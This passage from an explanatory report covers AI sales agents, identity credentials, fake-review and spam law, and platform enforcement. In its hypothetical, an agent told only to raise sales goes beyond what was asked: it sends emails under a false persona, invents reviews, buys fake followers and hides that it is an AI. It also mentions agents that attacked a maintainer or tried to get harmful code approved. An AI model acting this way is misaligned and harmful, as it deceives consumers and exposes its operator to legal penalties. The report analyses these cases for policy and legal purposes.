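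An issuer can also refuse people it dislikes, create credentials for people who don't exist, or lose control of its signing key. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign hackers used a stolen key to forge login tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. Having several issuers protects people from unfair refusal, but a marketplace that accepts credentials from all of them is only as safe as the most careless issuer. Outside audits would help, though somebody would have to choose and pay the auditors.

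**Rented and stolen identities.** People could verify an account and hand it to somebody else's agent for a fee. Adler and colleagues call an organised version an "authentication farm", and cite an estimate that the underground market for registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. If a marketplace allows one account per credential, each lender has only one account to rent out and cannot replace it after a ban. Renting would cost more than inventing a customer, but a seller with enough at stake could still afford it. Making stolen credentials easy to replace reduces what thieves gain, but it also makes it easier for people to get a second credential by pretending they lost the first.

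An agent can also change while keeping its name, which can hide the change. Zhang and colleagues, who adapted EigenTrust to agents, propose binding together the responsible user, the agent's code and a public record for holding them to account. An operator who swapped the code would fail the check. The researchers used a prototype to measure the overhead of the checks, but not how well the checks work in an open marketplace. Checking the code would also miss some changes, since a model supplier can update the model while the operator's code stays the same.

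It is also unclear which changes to an agent should start a new record, since some agents revise their own prompts. Starting one after every revision would erase honest agents' reputations whenever they improved, but never starting one might leave customers relying on ratings for software that no longer exists. A marketplace could instead show when an agent last changed and how customers have rated it since.

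**Shell companies.** An operator could name a company with no assets as the party behind its agent, run a dishonest campaign in the company's name and then abandon it. This kind of whitewashing costs only a registration fee. Linking the company to a personhood credential makes this harder to repeat, though the operator could pay somebody else to pose as the owner. A stake removes the need to find the real owner, because the company loses its deposit whoever owns it.

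### A verified seller can still lie

If Marta's agent writes that a battery "keeps your phone going all weekend", a valid signature shows that her agent wrote the claim, but not that the claim is true. Identification can still encourage honesty by giving a seller more to lose, but only if somebody discovers the lie.

A credential could instead certify the product or the agent's conduct. The issuer would then have to test the battery or read the agent's messages, which costs far more than checking a passport. If the seller pays for the certificate, the issuer also has a reason to be lenient. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. Research from 2009 found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

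## What the law and platform rules require

Regulators can fine a verified seller for lying, even though a certificate may not stop the lie. Suppose Marta, the battery seller, runs a small American company with some customers in Europe. She tells her agent to increase sales and stops watching it. Over the next month, the agent sends 500 sales emails as "Dana Hill", with no postal address and no way to unsubscribe. It posts 40 invented five-star reviews on a marketplace and buys 5,000 fake followers for the company's social media account. It never mentions that it is an AI.

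| What the agent did | Rule | Who answers for it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent emails without an address or opt-out | US CAN-SPAM Act | The seller and whoever sends the emails | $53,088 per email |
| Invented reviews | US rule on reviews | The business that writes, creates or sells them | $53,088 per violation |
| Invented reviews | EU consumer law | The business that posts or commissions them | Set nationally, but at least 4% of turnover in coordinated cross-border cases |
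| Invented reviews | UK consumer act of 2024 | The business that posts or commissions them | £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Bought followers | US rule on reviews | Buyer and seller, if they knew or should have known | $53,088 per violation |
| Hid that it is an AI | EU AI Act, Article 50 | The company that provides the agent | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
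| Hid that it is an AI | California's bot law | Whoever uses the bot, if they intended to mislead | $2,500 per violation, under a separate state law |

In theory, the emails alone could cost Marta $26.5 million. Actual penalties have been far smaller.

### The emails

CAN-SPAM lets a business email strangers without permission. According to the FTC's guide, each message must identify the business behind it, have an honest subject line, say clearly that it is an advertisement, and give a postal address. It must also offer a free way to opt out, and the business must honour opt-outs within 10 business days. These rules apply to single messages as well as bulk mailings, and to emails between businesses. CAN-SPAM has no rule about AI senders, but sending as "Dana Hill" probably breaks the requirement to identify the business. Using false information to register several email accounts can also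 be a crime, so an agent that opens an account for each fake persona puts its operator at greater risk.

The law covers only messages whose main purpose is commercial, so it doesn't cover the thank-you email to Rob Pike. It probably does cover Leo Ashford's email, which combined a free correction with an offer of paid research. A mixed message like that counts as commercial if a reasonable reader would conclude from the subject line that it advertises something, or from the body that its main purpose is to sell.

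Full compliance with CAN-SPAM would not have kept the emails out of Sebo's inbox, because the law doesn't limit how many senders may email one person. EU law is stricter and generally requires businesses to get a person's consent before sending them marketing email, though member states can set looser rules for company addresses.

### Hiding the AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who has to do what. The *provider*, the company that offers an agent under its own name, must design it so that people learn, by the first contact at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A provider outside Europe has the same duty if people in the EU receive the agent's output, unless that happens only incidentally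 or unforeseeably. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists AI agents among the systems covered, and William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* adds bots on social networks.

If Marta uses someone else's agent, she is only a *deployer*, a business that uses an AI system under its own authority. Deployers must label deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest, and a battery review is almost certainly neither. The agent's maker, the *provider*, would therefore be responsible for the missing disclosure. If Marta built the agent in-house and ran it under her company's name, she would be the provider.

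Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay did not apply to the other disclosure duties. A review website could look for these marks if they survive when an agent rewords the text or pastes it into a form.

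Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's age, disability or poverty, if they distort behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The distortion need not be intended. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. Losing $20 on a bad battery is unlikely to count as significant harm, but an agent that talked lonely pensioners out of their savings might break the rule. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. These bans took effect on 2 December, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes, but do not affect marketing.

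California's 2018 bot law prohibits using a bot to communicate with people in the state with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law concerns accounts on public websites and apps, so it fits the agent's social media posts better than its emails. New York's law on synthetic performers, in force since June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated people, so it would cover the AI influencer who recommends a face cream. A seller with a successful video could easily afford the penalty, which is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

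### Reviews and followers

The main American rule is the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), in force since 21 October 2024. Its text, attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), prohibits a business from writing or creating a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. A star rating counts as a review even without text. A fake score of 100 on ERC-8004 might therefore count too, but the rule refers to consumers, and it is unclear whether a rating that appears to come from another agent would qualify.

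The rule also covers followers, likes, views and comments that come from bots or hijacked accounts. Nobody may buy or sell them if they knew or should have known that they were fake and could misrepresent somebody's influence for a commercial purpose. The rule does not ban AI-generated presenters. FTC staff explain that an avatar's testimonial breaks the rule only if the testimonial itself is false. Under the rule, an avatar could therefore read out a real customer's words but not a testimonial from an invented customer. Using the avatar could still be deceptive under general consumer law.

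The rule also prohibits using threats or knowingly false accusations to get a customer's review removed. FTC staff say that intimidation can include character assassination. An agent that attacked an unhappy customer the way MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh could violate this prohibition. It would not have protected Shambaugh, though, because rejecting a code change isn't a consumer review.

In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans posting or commissioning false consumer reviews, and since 2022 it has also covered fake social endorsements such as bought likes. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025, and the Competition and Markets Authority can impose fines without going to court first.

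The marketplace's duties vary more between jurisdictions than Marta's do. In the US, the rule doesn't require websites that merely host reviews to check whether the reviews are real. A UK website that publishes reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fake ones out. In the EU, a website must take such steps if it claims that its reviews come from real customers.

If no specific rule fits, the FTC can use its general power to stop deceptive or unfair conduct. This power covers misleading claims such as "keeps your phone going all weekend", and it can also cover manipulation that involves no false statement. In a blog post, FTC staff warned companies against using AI to steer people into harmful decisions, "deliberately or not". A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. But the FTC usually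 cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general law, which is one reason the specific rule on reviews matters.

### If nobody ordered the deception

Marta would probably be responsible for what the agent did whether the law treated it like an employee or like a tool, even though she asked only for more sales and might argue that it acted alone. In the law of agency, an employer generally answers for what an employee does as part of the job, even if the employee disobeyed instructions. Software cannot be an agent in this legal sense because it isn't a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, instead treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

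What Marta knew can affect her penalty more than it affects whether she broke the rule. The US rule's ban on creating fake reviews has no knowledge requirement, but courts can impose civil penalties only for knowing violations, including those where the circumstances imply that the business knew. If the agent had bought the reviews from a broker instead of writing them, Marta would have broken the rule only if she knew or should have known that they were fake.

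FTC staff give these warning signs: reviews that appear too soon after purchase, an unusually large number of reviews in a short time, and reviews that describe the wrong product. If Marta sold ten batteries and received 40 reviews, she should have noticed. But the staff also say businesses have no general duty to investigate every review. Their examples involve outside firms and people, so it is unclear how much supervision a court would expect of someone who runs an agent.

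Laws that require proof of knowledge or intent give operators a reason not to check what their agents publish. New York's law on synthetic performers applies only to advertisers who actually know that an advert contains one. California's bot law requires an intent to mislead, which is hard to prove against someone who never read the bot's messages. EU consumer law avoids this problem because authorities can stop an unfair practice without proving intent or negligence.

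Some states also prevent defendants from blaming the software. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. Under a 2024 Utah law, businesses cannot escape consumer-protection rules by arguing that generative AI made the offending statement. These laws would rule out Marta's simplest excuse, but a customer or regulator would still have to prove the rest of the case.

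**A business that hires someone else.** If Marta paid a marketing firm whose agent ran the same campaign, CAN-SPAM could make both companies responsible for the emails. The firm would be liable for creating the fake reviews, and Marta would be liable for buying them if she should have known they were fake. But a company that commissions an advertisement without controlling how the firm uses AI is not a deployer under the AI Act.

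**A platform that supplies the agent.** A social network that only distributes an agent's posts is not a deployer either. A company such as PawLogic, which offers the agents themselves, would probably count as a provider if the agents write to people in the EU. American law is less clear when an agent sells its own services. The rule on reviews applies to people and commercial entities that sell something, and an agent cannot own property or pay a fine. A court would have to decide whether the business is the user who created the agent, the platform, or both.

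**The model's developer.** The FTC has retreated from pursuing companies whose tools write fake reviews. In 2024 it banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a feature that generated them. Mondaq's *FTC Updates (December 22* (2025) reports that the agency cancelled the order a year later because it decided that the alleged facts did not show a violation and that the order burdened innovation. The developer of a general-purpose model has an even stronger argument against liability than Rytr did, because reviews are a tiny part of what its product writes.

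### What companies have paid

The clearest enforcement case involving AI-written praise is against TruHeight, a company that sold supplements meant to make children taller. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Vanilla Chip LLC*, alleges that the company obtained about 176 fake Facebook and Instagram profiles, which posted comments written by ChatGPT. It also alleges that employees wrote many of the several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website. People clearly ordered this deception, since one of the founders complained to a contractor that the bots didn't sound like real people and told it to hide them from Facebook.

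The final order imposed a $4 million judgment, but the company and its founders could not afford the full amount, so the FTC suspended the rest once they paid $750,000. The company had taken in millions of dollars since 2020. The order also settled charges about false health claims, so it is impossible to tell how much of the payment was for the bots.

National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists the fake profiles among the violations of the new rule on reviews. But the complaint's charges under that rule cover only the employees' reviews and the discounts for five-star reviews. The complaint addresses the profiles under general deception law. Most of the activity it describes took place in 2023, before the rule existed.

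Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) describes two cases from October 2026 in which the FTC applied the rule and the general law differently. GovAssist had advertised its good reviews on another website, and many of those reviews were allegedly fabricated. The complaint did not identify who had written or bought them, so the FTC charged the company only with deceiving people by presenting the reviews as genuine. Digital Forensics had allegedly told its employees to post reviews and paid others to do so, and the FTC charged it under both the rule and the general law. The GovAssist approach could also help with agents. If investigators cannot prove who posted Marta's reviews, they could still pursue her for advertising that customers love her batteries.

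Adaptive Security's *CAN-SPAM Act Requirements* lists the largest penalty under the email law as the $2.95 million that the camera company Verkada paid in 2024. The maximum penalty for 56 emails would be about the same.

No agent in these cases started deceiving people on its own, so the questions about Marta's knowledge remain untested. Enforcement has also been slow. The FTC sent ten warning letters in December 2025 and announced its first case under the rule on reviews in April 2026, 18 months after the rule took effect. Customers cannot sue under the rule. Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, a separate federal law on false advertising, but a small honest seller may not be able to afford the lawsuit.

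### What platforms do

Platforms can act faster than regulators, and TruHeight's records give a rare view of how their enforcement affected a company using fake profiles. By October 2023, about five months after the company hired the contractor, 97 of the 176 fake profiles still worked. Facebook and Instagram had suspended almost 50 in a single week, and the contractor reported that people flagged about 15 of every 100 comments. The contractor had expected losses of about this size. Suspensions had become a business expense, and a seller could replace the lost profiles by buying more.

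Other platforms mostly publish how much they remove. The Indian Express reports that Google researchers looked for groups of YouTube accounts with similar upload speeds and repetitive templates, and that YouTube removed 130,000 channels in six months. TikTok has automatically labelled more than 3 billion AI-generated videos, and LinkedIn has added a button for reporting low-quality AI content. These figures don't measure how much deceptive promotion remains. X has banned apps that in effect paid bots to post. That may be a better approach to spam because it removes the reward for posting and doesn't require X to determine who wrote each message.

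Qwoted, which connects journalists with experts, checks identities and uses software to flag accounts that pitch unusually often. Waugh reports that it turns away about 50 people a day at registration and still finds at least 15 violations a day among those it admits. Qwoted removed a finance expert called James Allen, who repeatedly submitted AI-generated comments and failed its identity check, but only after publications including CBS News and the New York Post had featured him dozens of times.

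Software projects have tried to control what agents submit instead of banning them. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes the rules at AutoGPT, a project with around 150 open pull requests, many from agents:

- Contributors must follow a template, or the project may close the request automatically.
- The change must come with enough automated tests before anyone can merge it.
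- Somebody must sign a legal agreement through a browser within a week.

The maintainer, Nicholas Tindle, says that agents began following the template before the project had closed anything automatically. He says requests that don't work have almost disappeared, though many still don't fit the project's plans. This is one maintainer's account without before-and-after figures, but it suggests that clear instructions can improve the behaviour of agents that aren't trying to cause harm. Such instructions would not have stopped Mythos 5, which was trying to get harmful code approved.

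The signature is meant to bring a person into the process. It works partly because agents are bad at logging in through a browser, so it will become less useful as they improve. Maintainers can also turn off pull requests or, like the database project SQLite, accept bug reports but no outside code. Either policy protects their time but removes a way for honest newcomers to prove themselves.

### Honest users and the cost of checking

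Stricter detection catches more fakes but also accuses more honest people. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 honest sellers and 100 dishonest ones, and its software flags 90% of the dishonest sellers and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 90 dishonest sellers and 100 honest ones, so if the marketplace banned everyone flagged without review, it would ban more honest sellers than dishonest ones. Having a person review each case for 15 minutes would take nearly 48 hours.

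Substack ran into a similar problem with a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a post. Some newsletter writers complained that it mislabelled their work and left them to defend their reputations against a score they couldn't inspect. YouTube's approach could also catch honest people who publish a lot. Neither system measures deception, since a seller can use AI to write an accurate description or write a false one by hand.

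More careful checks cost more. AutoGPT's most thorough check uses eight agents to run the software and test each change, and the project now reserves it for very small and very large requests. A small refundable deposit for each submission would shift some of that cost to the sender, but it would disadvantage newcomers, as other deposits do.

Rules are even harder to enforce against sellers abroad. Qwoted traces much of its spam to agencies in the Philippines, Pakistan, India and Ukraine. The AI Act covers foreign companies whose agents write to Europeans, but a regulator still has to find the company and collect the fine. The FTC could not collect most of its judgment even from TruHeight, an American company whose owners it could name. When the operator is anonymous and overseas, a platform can usually do no more than close the account and keep back any money it still holds. The operator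 can still return under a new identity, a practice called whitewashing.
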